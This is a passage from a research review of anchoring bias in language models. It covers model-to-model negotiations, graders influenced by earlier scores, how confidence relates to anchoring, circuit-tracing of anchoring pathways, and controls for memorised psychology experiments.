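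The low scores are less informative, because a model that can recall these answers may still anchor on harder questions. In Bose's tests, gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0 on familiar facts but 0.90 to 1.01 on invented quantities. Bose points out that people who know something about a quantity give the anchor partial weight, and that the model seems to lack this middle ground. To look for it, researchers would need questions for which a model has some evidence but not enough to settle the answer.

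The study also tested whether models would anchor less if they gave five estimates with weights, which the researcher then averaged. This reduced Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers from 0.946 to 0.338, but raised gpt-oss-120b's, which was already low, from 0.039 to 0.197. Asking for several estimates therefore does not reliably reduce anchoring.

AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation*, it compares several ways of putting an anchor in a prompt. This addition is useful because people respond very differently to an anchor in a comparison question than to a number that happens to appear nearby.

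### Price negotiations between model agents

In a negotiation, the anchor is usually the other side's opening offer. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate over 161 items from classified advertisements. One model played the seller and the other the buyer, each with a target price. In some negotiations, the researchers told the seller to anchor by opening above its target. They ran each version twice per item, with randomly chosen personality traits for the agents, which gave 322 negotiations per version.

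They scored the results from the buyer's point of view:

$$\text{buyer's utility} = \frac{\text{buyer's maximum price} - \text{agreed price}}{\text{buyer's maximum price} - \text{buyer's target price}}$$

A buyer who pays the target price scores 1, and one who pays the maximum scores 0. The researchers set the maximum 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. They used it only for scoring and did not tell the agents about it.

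In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was 2,550 dollars and the buyer's was 1,530, so the buyer's maximum was 2,244. In the ordinary version, the seller opened at 2,550 and the two sides agreed on 2,150, which gave the buyer a utility of 94/714, or 0.13. When told to use anchoring, the seller opened at 2,750 and they agreed on 2,450, which gave the buyer a utility of −206/714, or −0.29.

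The same thing happened on average with all four models. The last column below shows the results when the researchers also told the buyer about the seller's strategy.

| Model playing both roles | Buyer's utility, ordinary seller | Seller told to anchor | Buyer told about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
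| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

In the apartment example, the opening offer rose by 200 dollars but the agreed price rose by 300, an anchoring index of 1.5. This suggests that the higher opening number was not the only cause of the higher price. An instruction to use a negotiating tactic could also make a seller less willing to compromise. To isolate the effect of the number, researchers could set the opening offer themselves and give the seller the same instructions each time.

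The opening offer also gave the buyer evidence about the seller's target, which the buyer did not know. A high asking price usually suggests that the seller wants more, so it was reasonable for the buyer to expect to pay more, even though the target was the same in both versions. A buyer who knows that the seller is deliberately starting high should give the offer less weight. All four models did somewhat better with this information, but GPT-4o improved only slightly. This is better evidence of a bias than the first comparison, although the buyers still didn't know how far the seller had inflated the price.

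Takenami and colleagues also tested reasoning models as buyers and concluded that reasoning reduces anchoring. Their results support this more clearly for QwQ than for OpenAI's o1. When the buyer did not know about the tactic, utility fell by 0.26 for QwQ, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5, the model it was built from. For o1, utility fell by 0.40, about the same as the 0.38 for GPT-4o. When the buyer did know, utility fell by 0.20 for o1 and 0.32 for GPT-4o, and did not fall for QwQ. Reasoning may therefore help o1 by letting it make better use of a warning.

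In 32 of the 50 negotiations the researchers examined, GPT-4o as the buyer agreed to a higher price when the seller used anchoring, yet reported greater satisfaction on the questionnaire. Human negotiators can also be satisfied with a worse deal. A model's own report of how a negotiation went is a poor check on the price it agreed to.

### Graders that see an earlier score

Companies often use one language model to grade another's work. If the work fails, the system may ask for a revision and send it to the grader with the earlier score attached. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the earlier score affects the new grade.

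Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The first version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The second added that the text was a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers chose the earlier scores at random, always below 4, but presented them as genuine. The table compares the third version with the first.

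| Grader | Change in average grade | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in grades was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, though it was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. The effect was weakest for code reviews.

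Every earlier score was a fail, so the graders may have given lower grades in reaction to the failure rather than because the number anchored them. A more detailed test of GPT-4.1 on one summary helps separate these effects. The researchers showed the model earlier scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9 and measured how much its grade rose for each extra point in the earlier score. This slope is similar to an anchoring index.

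| Prompt | Grade without earlier score | Average grade with earlier score | Change | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Ignore earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier scores stopped the size of those scores from influencing its grades, but the grades still fell by about as much as they did without the warning. The warning therefore worked as measured by the anchoring index, but not for a company that wants an independent grade. Step-by-step reasoning made both problems worse, although this was tested on only one text and one model.

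The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages that a company had checked for compliance with its rules. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it did not see the old label, but only 11.3% when it did. The classifier had labelled the other 219 correctly, so the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label for these, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. A warning to ignore the earlier label prevented this fall. With the warning, GPT-4.1 also corrected more of the classifier's errors when it saw the old label, 22.5%. But it corrected 29.7% with the same warning and no label, so the label still seemed to have some influence.

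It is less clear whether GPT-4.1 was wrong to consider the old labels. The classifier had labelled 49.7% of the messages correctly. The figures for the two groups imply that GPT-4.1 labelled 48.8% correctly on its own, so a genuine label from the classifier was about as reliable as its own judgement. Giving that label some weight would be reasonable, but the test included only wrong labels, so following them could never help. The random scores were not real evidence, but the graders could not detect that. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore describe their finding as a failure of independence, not as proof that models knowingly follow random values.

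A company that uses a second grading to catch mistakes in the first still needs the two gradings to be independent. The simplest way to do this is to leave the earlier score out of the prompt.

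## How confidence and internal pathways govern a model's anchoring

The same irrelevant number can shift a model's answer a lot on one question and barely at all on another. Owusu and Feldman tested whether the difference depends on how confident the model was before it saw the number. They gave 50 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest Dataset to three Llama models with 8 billion parameters and three Qwen models with 7 billion. In each family, one model had only pretraining, one had instruction tuning, and one was distilled, meaning it had learned from text written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

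Each question appeared once as a control prompt, once after a low anchor and once after a high one. The question about Gandhi's age at death, for example, followed either "The slot machine stopped on 64" or the same sentence with 79. Owusu and Feldman read the probabilities of nine candidate answers, including both anchors, instead of sampling written answers. They then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

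### Confidence and the size of the shift

Certainty is the highest probability that the model gives to any candidate in the control prompt. It shows how strongly the model favours one answer, whether or not that answer is right. To measure the effect of an anchor, Owusu and Feldman used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in probability, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{total variation distance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| p_i^{\text{anchor}} - p_i^{\text{control}} \right|$$

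A distance of 0 means the anchor changed nothing, and 1 means all the probability moved to answers that had none before. The invented example below has three candidates and an anchor of 79. The last two columns show two ways a model might respond.

| Candidate age | Control | Shift towards the anchor | Shift away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 72 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 79 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
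| Expected answer | 72.5 | 74.7 | 70.3 |

The model's certainty is 0.50, the probability it gives to the answer 72 in the control prompt. When the model shifts towards the anchor, the distance is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20)/2, or 0.20, so a fifth of the probability has moved to a different answer. The distance is also 0.20 when the model shifts away from the anchor, so the direction has to be checked separately.

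Certainty predicted resistance to anchors. For each extra standard deviation of certainty, the distance was 0.037 lower in a regression that pooled all 600 results, and 0.052 lower in one that allowed for differences between models and between questions. Accuracy, measured by the model's error without an anchor, made no significant difference once certainty was in the regression. A model that is confidently wrong should therefore resist an irrelevant number about as well as one that is confidently right. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman expanded the test to 99 questions. The link between certainty and resistance could be useful in practice, because a company can measure a model's certainty without knowing the correct answer.

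Part of the link between certainty and resistance is simple arithmetic, however. A language model works out its probabilities from raw scores $z$, called logits:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The candidates' scores in Owusu and Feldman's study work the same way. Suppose an anchor adds 1 to the score of the candidate that matches it. If the three candidates start with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the anchor matches one of the two less likely candidates, the distance is 0.24. If they start at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the same increase in score produces a distance of 0.08.

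If this were the whole explanation, certainty would still be a useful warning sign, but the result would not show that a confident model handles the anchor differently. Owusu and Feldman suggest a possible parallel with the resource-rational theory of human anchoring, though the arithmetic could produce the same pattern without any trade-off between effort and accuracy.

### Differences between models and anchors

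The relationship between certainty and resistance varied between models. The table shows how much the distance changed per standard deviation of certainty, how much larger the distance was after high anchors than after low ones, and how often the expected answer moved towards the anchor.

| Model | Change per standard deviation of certainty | Extra distance after high anchors | Moved towards low anchor | Moved towards high anchor |
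|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pretrained only | −0.055 | 0.056 | 92% | 92% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −0.053 | 0.035 | 64% | 78% |
| Llama, distilled | −0.066 | 0.023 | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen, pretrained only | −0.023 | 0.046 | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −0.084 | 0.128 | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen, distilled | −0.017 | 0.025 | 74% | 90% |

When Owusu and Feldman pooled the two pretrained models, confidence had no significant effect on resistance to anchoring, but it had a clear effect in the instruction-tuned and distilled models. They conclude that later training strengthens the link between confidence and resistance. The results for individual models support this less well. Instruction tuning made the link much stronger in Qwen but left it almost unchanged in Llama. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two pretrained models express confidence on different scales, so pooling them would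 hide the link. Later training may have made the models' confidence easier to compare, and also changed how well it predicts resistance.

High anchors had a larger effect than low ones in all six models, and the difference was statistically significant in four. This could be a real asymmetry, but the regressions did not control for how far each anchor was from the model's own estimate. For a quantity that can't be negative, a high anchor can be much further from the true value than a low one can.

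The instruction-tuned Qwen model moved towards low anchors only half the time, the rate expected by chance. Its total variation distance after a low anchor may therefore reflect a general disturbance from the extra sentence. The other models mostly moved towards the anchor, and across all six models, 82.5% of shifts were in that direction.

### How much the anchor contributes to each answer

Valencia-Clavijo used probabilities for a different purpose, which was to estimate how much of a model's output is due to the anchor rather than to the rest of the prompt. The prompts had four parts: an opening scene such as a spinning wheel, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. Any of these can be present or absent, which makes 16 versions of each prompt. The anchor's contribution to an answer is the average change in that answer's log probability when the anchor joins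 each of the eight combinations of the other parts:

$$\text{contribution} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{S}\left[\ln P(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ and anchor}) - \ln P(\text{answer} \mid S)\right]$$

Here $S$ is one combination of the other three parts. This is a Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory that John Banzhaf used in the 1960s to analyse voting power.

The expected answer was higher after the high anchor in 58 of the 60 cases (six models and five questions, each with two pairs of anchors). With the 1974 experiment's anchors of 10 and 65, the typical gap was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in that experiment, which used different questions. But the anchor's contribution, averaged over all 101 possible answers, was higher for the high anchor in only 40 cases. In GPT-Neo, the expected answer rose in all ten cases, while the average contribution fell in eight.

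These results don't conflict, because the average contribution is little guide to which answers became more likely. If a high anchor made every answer from 0% to 100% twice as likely as a low anchor did, its average contribution would be higher by ln 2, or 0.69, but the expected answer would stay the same because rescaling the probabilities would cancel out the change. An anchor can also move probability towards high answers while lowering the average contribution across all answers. The expected answer is therefore a better measure of anchoring. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out how the anchor changes the expected answer.

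### Activation patching

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's position separately. Researchers call the numbers that these components produce activations. Activation patching tests what a component does by copying its activations from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with two prompts about landmarks:

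1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record its preference between "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one component's activations with those saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt.
4. Repeat the third step for every other component of interest.

If replacing a component's activations makes "Paris" more likely, that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. A common measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose this difference is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −2 for the Colosseum, and 1 after the replacement. The replacement raised the difference by 3 of the 6 points that separate the two prompts, so it recovered half of the effect.

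Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt shows whether a component is enough to restore "Paris". Copying in the other direction shows whether the model needs that component to produce "Paris". If the answer requires two components, restoring only one won't bring it back, but disrupting either one will remove it. The method also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Comparing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum won't find the components that make the model answer with a city, because both prompts call for one.

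Huang and colleagues applied activation patching to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They chose ten SynAnchors questions on which a model had shown anchoring, six two-step questions and four with irrelevant numbers. They used random noise to disrupt the important tokens, including the anchor and the subject of the question, and then restored the original activations at one token and layer at a time. They did not compare the anchored prompt with a control prompt.

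Restoring the anchor helped only before the middle layers, and it helped less than restoring the subject of the final question. Restoring the words "higher" and "lower" also had some effect, but restoring the model's own reply to the comparison question had hardly any. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens mainly in the early layers.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Information about a number has to enter the model at the number's position, and attention heads can then carry it forward to the position where the answer appears. After that, the anchor's own position would stop mattering, even if later layers caused most of the change in the estimate. Huang and colleagues did not report results for the final position separately. And because the original run already included the anchor, their method measures how much each token contributes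 to the whole anchored answer, not how much it shifts the answer from what it would otherwise have been.

Random noise can also give misleading results. In a test of factual recall, Zhang and Nanda found that noise made the most important layers of GPT-2 XL appear two to five times as influential as replacing one landmark with another did. They suspect that noise disrupts the model by giving it inputs unlike its training data.

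### Tracing the anchor through a circuit

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, made a more direct comparison. They turned 100 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest Dataset into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer and both anchors. The anchor again came from a slot machine. In the control prompt, a string of X's with the same token count replaced the anchor. They tested the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

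Low anchors lowered the average expected answer and high anchors raised it in all four models. The shift was largest in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, at 14% of the range of options for low anchors and 20% for high ones. In the pretrained Llama model, it was only about 4% for each. The instruction-tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of questions when there were nine options, but on only 2% when there were two.

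Owusu and colleagues traced the effect using the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the anchor's option. High anchors reduced this difference by an average of 7.1 in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, which makes the correct option about 1,200 times less likely relative to the anchor's. The measure generally tracked the shift in the expected answer, but much more closely in some cases than others. The correlation was 0.75 for high anchors in the pretrained Llama model and only 0.18 in the instruction-tuned one.

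They then looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. A model of this size has too many connections between components to patch one by one, so they estimated each connection's effect by multiplying the change in its activations between the two prompts by how sensitive the logit difference was to that change. A connection scores highly if the anchor changes its activations and that change affects the answer. The best version of the method averaged the sensitivity over a series of steps between the two prompts.

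A high score is only an estimate, so the researchers tested the top-ranked connections together. They ran the control prompt, left these connections as they were, and replaced everything else with activations from the anchored prompt. This tested whether protecting a few connections from the anchor would protect the answer:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{anchored}}}{m_{\text{control}} - m_{\text{anchored}}}$$

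Here $m$ is the average logit difference. If it is 3 with the control prompt, 1 with the anchored prompt and 2.8 with the circuit protected, recovery is (2.8 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 0.9. Owusu and colleagues repeated the test with circuits of different sizes and used the area under the resulting curve as an overall score. The table compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of connections.

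| Model | Anchor | Overall score, components | Overall score, connections | Recovery with top 5% of connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pretrained only | Low | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Qwen, pretrained only | High | 0.66 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | Low | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | High | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| Llama, pretrained only | Low | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
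| Llama, pretrained only | High | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | Low | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | High | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The overall scores for connections are all above 0.9, but they make the circuits seem more compact than they are. The score covers circuits of every size up to the whole network, so it can be high even when small circuits recover little of the effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the top 5% of connections recovered only 41% of the effect of low anchors, even though the overall score was 0.92. The circuits still did far better than random sets of 5% of the connections, which recovered almost nothing.

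The models processed low and high anchors through similar pathways. Within each model, the top 5% of connections for one anchor included about two thirds of those for the other, and a circuit found with low anchors generally worked for high ones too. The important connections were mostly in the middle and later layers in Qwen, but in earlier layers in Llama. Huang and colleagues had tested only Llama, so their finding that anchoring acts in early layers may not apply to other model families.

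Instruction tuning left the anchoring effect in roughly the same layers but changed which connections mattered most. In the pretrained Qwen model, the top 5% of its connections recovered 92% of the effect of low anchors. Connections chosen using the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29% in the pretrained model. Anyone who found a way to block anchoring in a pretrained model would therefore need to test it again after further training.

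### How much a pathway explains

These experiments are good evidence that the number causes the shift. The anchored and control prompts are the same except for the number, and protecting certain connections from its influence largely restores the original logit difference. The evidence about which connections matter is weaker. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that this family of methods gives unstable results on three standard tasks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the version Owusu and colleagues preferred can find significantly different circuits when researchers draw a new sample of similar prompts. The two-thirds overlap between the circuits for low and high anchors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits for the same anchor would overlap on different questions.

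A circuit also doesn't show that a model anchors in the same way as a person. Explanations of human anchoring involve things like remembered facts, gradual adjustment and guesses about what the experimenter means, and a list of important connections doesn't show whether a model does anything comparable. The task had no comparison question, and people barely respond to a number that is merely present, so the models' shifts may even be a way they differ from people.

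A simpler possibility is that the models tend to repeat what they have just seen. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that a language model gives a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. For example, putting "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. This effect, which the researchers call contextual entrainment, often made the repeated token 10 to 100 times as likely and occurred in all five models they tested, including both versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

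Replacing the anchor with X's can't rule this out, because it removes the repeated number along with the anchor. Under both explanations, 79 becomes more likely after a slot machine stops on 79. The multiple-choice version makes repetition less direct, since the model answers with a letter. But a model could still match the number to the option that contains it and favour that option's letter.

The relative probabilities of the other answers can help distinguish repeating the anchor from shifting towards it. Raising the logit of one answer leaves the ratios between the probabilities of the others unchanged. In the three-answer example, 72 was 2.5 times as likely as 64 under the control prompt. That ratio would stay the same if the model only repeated the anchor, 79. When the model shifted towards 79, the ratio rose to 4, so 72 became more likely relative to 64 even though it had not appeared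 in the prompt. Researchers could look for the same pattern in real results, or leave the anchor out of the answer options.

Niu and colleagues also disabled the attention heads responsible for repetition. For questions about capital cities, they identified 36 such heads among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. With all heads active, a distracting city mentioned earlier in the prompt ranked about 38th on average among the model's possible next tokens. With the 36 heads disabled, it fell to about 1,290th, much closer to its rank of about 1,757th when the prompt didn't mention it. Disabling the heads had little effect on the model's other abilities.

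Niu and colleagues found different heads for different kinds of question, which would make the test harder to apply to anchoring. Later work suggests that many of the heads are shared. Liu and Chu's *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that switching off a common set of 2% to 4% of heads reduced the repetition of whole sentences across many kinds of question. Zheng and Shi's *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) also found substantial overlap. If switching off these shared heads in Llama removed the effect of the slot machine's number, repetition would be the better explanation, but if answers near the number still became more likely, repetition could not be the whole cause.

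## Telling a bias from a memorised experiment

When a language model gives human-like answers in a classic experiment, it may have a general tendency to respond that way, or it may have learned from textbooks and papers how participants are supposed to respond.

Bose built a benchmark called PsyAgentBench to tell a bias from a memorised experiment. Each experiment has four main versions. The named versions identify the experiment to the model, for example as a study on anchoring bias. The blind versions present the same task as routine work, without psychological terms. Both kinds come with either the textbook content or invented content of the same structure. For anchoring, questions about invented commodities replaced general-knowledge questions. Bose also tried using one sentence of the prompt to give the model an agreeable or a disagreeable personality.

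### Anchoring and conformity compared

The table shows the median anchoring index of gpt-oss-120B, the only model that took the anchoring test, when it had no assigned personality.

| Content | Blind | Named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Invented | 0.951 | 1.010 |

Assigning the model a personality barely changed these figures. Naming the experiment did not produce anchoring on the textbook questions or prevent it on the invented ones. On 3% to 4% of the invented questions, the model gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger than an implausibly small anchor, so it apparently had some information about what a reasonable quantity would be.

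Conformity depended heavily on the name. In Solomon Asch's well-known experiment, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth after several accomplices all gave the same wrong answer. Participants gave the group's answer about 37% of the time. Bose wrote the accomplices' answers into the prompt and, for the invented version, replaced the lines with strings of symbols. The table shows how often each model agreed with the group.

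| Model | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 39.2% |

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the correct answer about the lines and then said that it was following the group. A researcher who ran only the textbook version, which named the experiment, would have concluded that the model was highly conformist, but it never conformed when the prompt left out the name.

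The name may have led the model to act out a result it had learned, or the model may have taken the word "conformity" as an instruction. Bose suggests checking which by giving the model a wrong name, for example by calling a conformity task an anchoring study, but has not run that test.

Llama 3.3 70B shows a clearer sign of having memorised the experiment. When given an agreeable personality and told the experiment's name, it conformed to the group 46.2% of the time on the textbook lines but only 3.8% of the time on the invented symbols. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama models had error rates of up to 10% on the symbols even without a group to mislead them.

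New content does not remove every effect of memory, as Bose's framing experiment shows. People tend to choose a sure outcome over a gamble when the options are described as gains, and the gamble when they are described as losses. In the blind versions, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure outcome almost equally often under both descriptions. When Bose named the experiment, the gap was 62 percentage points on the textbook problem and 79 on an invented one. A model that had memorised only the textbook figures should have shown a smaller gap on the invented problem. But gpt-oss-120B could have learned that framing experiments produce such a gap and applied this to new material.

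However, a name doesn't always produce the expected result. People often continue with a failing project because of what they have already spent, and textbooks discuss this sunk cost effect at length. gpt-oss-120B showed essentially none of it in any version, though it was told in the prompts that continuing had poor prospects, which made the sensible choice fairly obvious.

The anchoring result has narrower support than the conformity result. It comes from one model, one set of textbook questions and one set of invented ones. Neither set included questions about quantities on which the model had partial information.

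### Why the index alone cannot identify a bias

An index of 0.95 looks extreme, but whether it is a mistake depends on what the model knew and where the number came from. Suppose again that $u$ is a judge's typical error without the anchor and $s$ is the typical error of the anchor's source. If the two errors are independent and the judge moves a fraction $w$ of the way to the anchor, the average squared error is:

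$$\text{average squared error} = (1 - w)^2 u^2 + w^2 s^2$$

This is smallest when $w = u^2/(u^2 + s^2)$, the weight that a rational judge would have given another person's forecast in the tests on GPT-4. If the high and low anchors come from equally reliable sources, both estimates should move the same fraction of the way towards their anchors, so $w$ is also the rational anchoring index.

Suppose the question is how many tonnes of a commodity a country sells in a year, and the anchor comes from a source that is typically off by 100 tonnes.

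| What the judge knows | Typical error without the anchor | Rational index, source off by 100 | Rational index, random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About as much as the source | 100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Almost nothing | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0 |

A random number gets no weight in any row, because even a judge who can only guess has no reason to guess higher after the wheel lands on a high number.

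gpt-oss-120B's two results fit the first and last rows for an informative anchor, and the human average of about 0.49 fits the middle one. A perfectly rational judge could therefore produce all three. But a judge who gave half weight to every number, whatever its source, would also score 0.5. The two judges differ only when the number is random, where the rational one drops to 0 and the other stays at 0.5. The size of the bias is the gap between the observed index and the rational one.

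*CBEval* (2024), a set of bias tests for language models, includes a prompt in which the model has to estimate the number of jellybeans in a hidden jar and is told that a friend guesses 750. The friend may have seen the jar, so an answer near 750 could be sensible. *CBEval* also used Shapley scores, which divide the credit for an answer among the words in the prompt, to look for the anchor's influence. These scores can show that the number affected the answer, but not that the model should have ignored it.

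For similar reasons, comparing answers with the truth is not enough to identify anchoring bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a bias as a systematic, reproducible deviation from correct answers that researchers can compute. For anchoring, this definition works only if researchers compute the right weight for the anchor as well as the true value, because a careful judge who gives reasonable weight to a misleading source will also end up away from the truth.

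Nobody can observe $u$ directly in a model. The spread of its answers without an anchor is a poor substitute, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Researchers could get around this by varying $s$. If $u$ is 100, the rational index is 0.8 for a source that is typically off by 50 and 0.2 for one that is typically off by 200. If a model weighs evidence, its index should fall steeply as the stated reliability drops, even if the exact figures are wrong. If it copies numbers, the index should barely change.

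### How much models remember

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a review of this kind of research, criticises many studies for giving models prompts copied unchanged from published psychology experiments. It recommends keeping an experiment's structure but changing its wording, characters and task order. Tasks newly generated by a computer are even safer.

Contamination can also hide a bias. Hagendorff and colleagues report that human-like biases common in earlier models had largely disappeared from newer ones by 2023, either because the models reasoned better or because the tests had leaked into their training data. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that large, advanced models often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs, while their answers in tasks about preferences become more human-like. The idea that models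 have read about biases and learned to avoid them does not easily explain both trends, since the literature covers both kinds of task.

The most detailed measurement of memorised test material concerns questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires about personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The baselines for the last three rows assume random guessing on a questionnaire with five traits and a five-point scale.

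| Test | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between recalled and real questions | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Missing keywords supplied | 39% | 79% | None |
| Accuracy in matching questions to traits (F1 score) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Average error in scoring the answers | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 |
| Average error in hitting a target score | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 |

Only the first two rows are good tests of memory. The baseline of 0.32 is the similarity between a real question and a short definition of the trait it measures, so the average model's recalled questions were no closer to the real ones than a definition would be. GPT-5 clearly did better. The other three tests are much easier to pass by understanding the questions. Someone who had never seen the personality questionnaire could tell that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" concerns extraversion,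 and could choose an answer that gives a low score. Han and colleagues count all these results as contamination, but they are at least as good a reason to distrust questionnaires on which a model can produce a chosen score.

They also didn't test whether the models that had memorised more gave different answers when simply taking the questionnaire. A model can memorise a result without reproducing it. The Llama models had very probably learned about Asch's experiment, yet they hardly ever conformed unless they were given an agreeable personality, even when Bose named the experiment.

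Researchers can also ask a model to recall the result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), which used language models to reanalyse published data, gave a model each paper's reference and main claim, but not the data, and asked for the effect size. It flagged a study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 of the published Cohen's *d*. Some guesses will be that close by chance, about one in ten if true effects and guesses were both spread evenly between 0 and 1. For anchoring, researchers could similarly ask a model for Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchors and median estimates before running their questions.

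A stronger control is to use experiments that became public after the model's training data ends. *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, whose data ended in December 2023, on five papers from 2024. The researchers checked that no earlier versions had been available online. This isn't possible for anchoring itself, which has been famous for fifty years. New questions can prevent a model from recalling the old answers, but it will still have learned that people's estimates follow the anchor. The same limit applies to *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), which changed the details of three of its four classic experiments.

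### Artefacts and controls

Memory is only one of the things that can produce or hide an anchoring effect.

| Artefact | How it affects the result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | The model gives the true value after any anchor | Use quantities that the model only partly knows |
| Memorised experiment | The model reproduces the published finding | Use new questions, and compare named and blind versions |
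| Anchor as evidence | A rational judge would also follow the number | Say that the number is random, and compare it with a reliable source |
| Repetition of a recent number | Any number in the prompt becomes a likelier answer | Leave the anchor out of the answer options, and check whether nearby answers also become likelier |
| Option order | The model favours the first or last option | Shuffle the options |
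| Prompt wording | The effect appears with one phrasing but not another | Use many phrasings, and count each as one observation |
| Scoring | The measure counts noise or discards refusals | Keep the direction of the shift, report refusals and compare several measures |

Some controls create new problems. If the quantity is invented, the model has no evidence except the anchor. Shaki and colleagues avoided this by having models count symbols in strings. Counting tasks are the easiest way to give a model partial knowledge of the answer, and a longer or messier string makes it less certain.

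Option order is well known to affect models' answers. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that every model in the Salamandra family favoured the first answer to multiple-choice questions, though less strongly after instruction tuning. Models can also favour the last option or a common word. Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues examined both tendencies, along with two others, in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*. A steady preference for the first option cancels out when researchers compare high and low anchors using the same list, but not when they count how often the model picks the anchor itself. In a list that runs from small to large, the low anchor is near the top, so it would seem to have a stronger effect than the high one.

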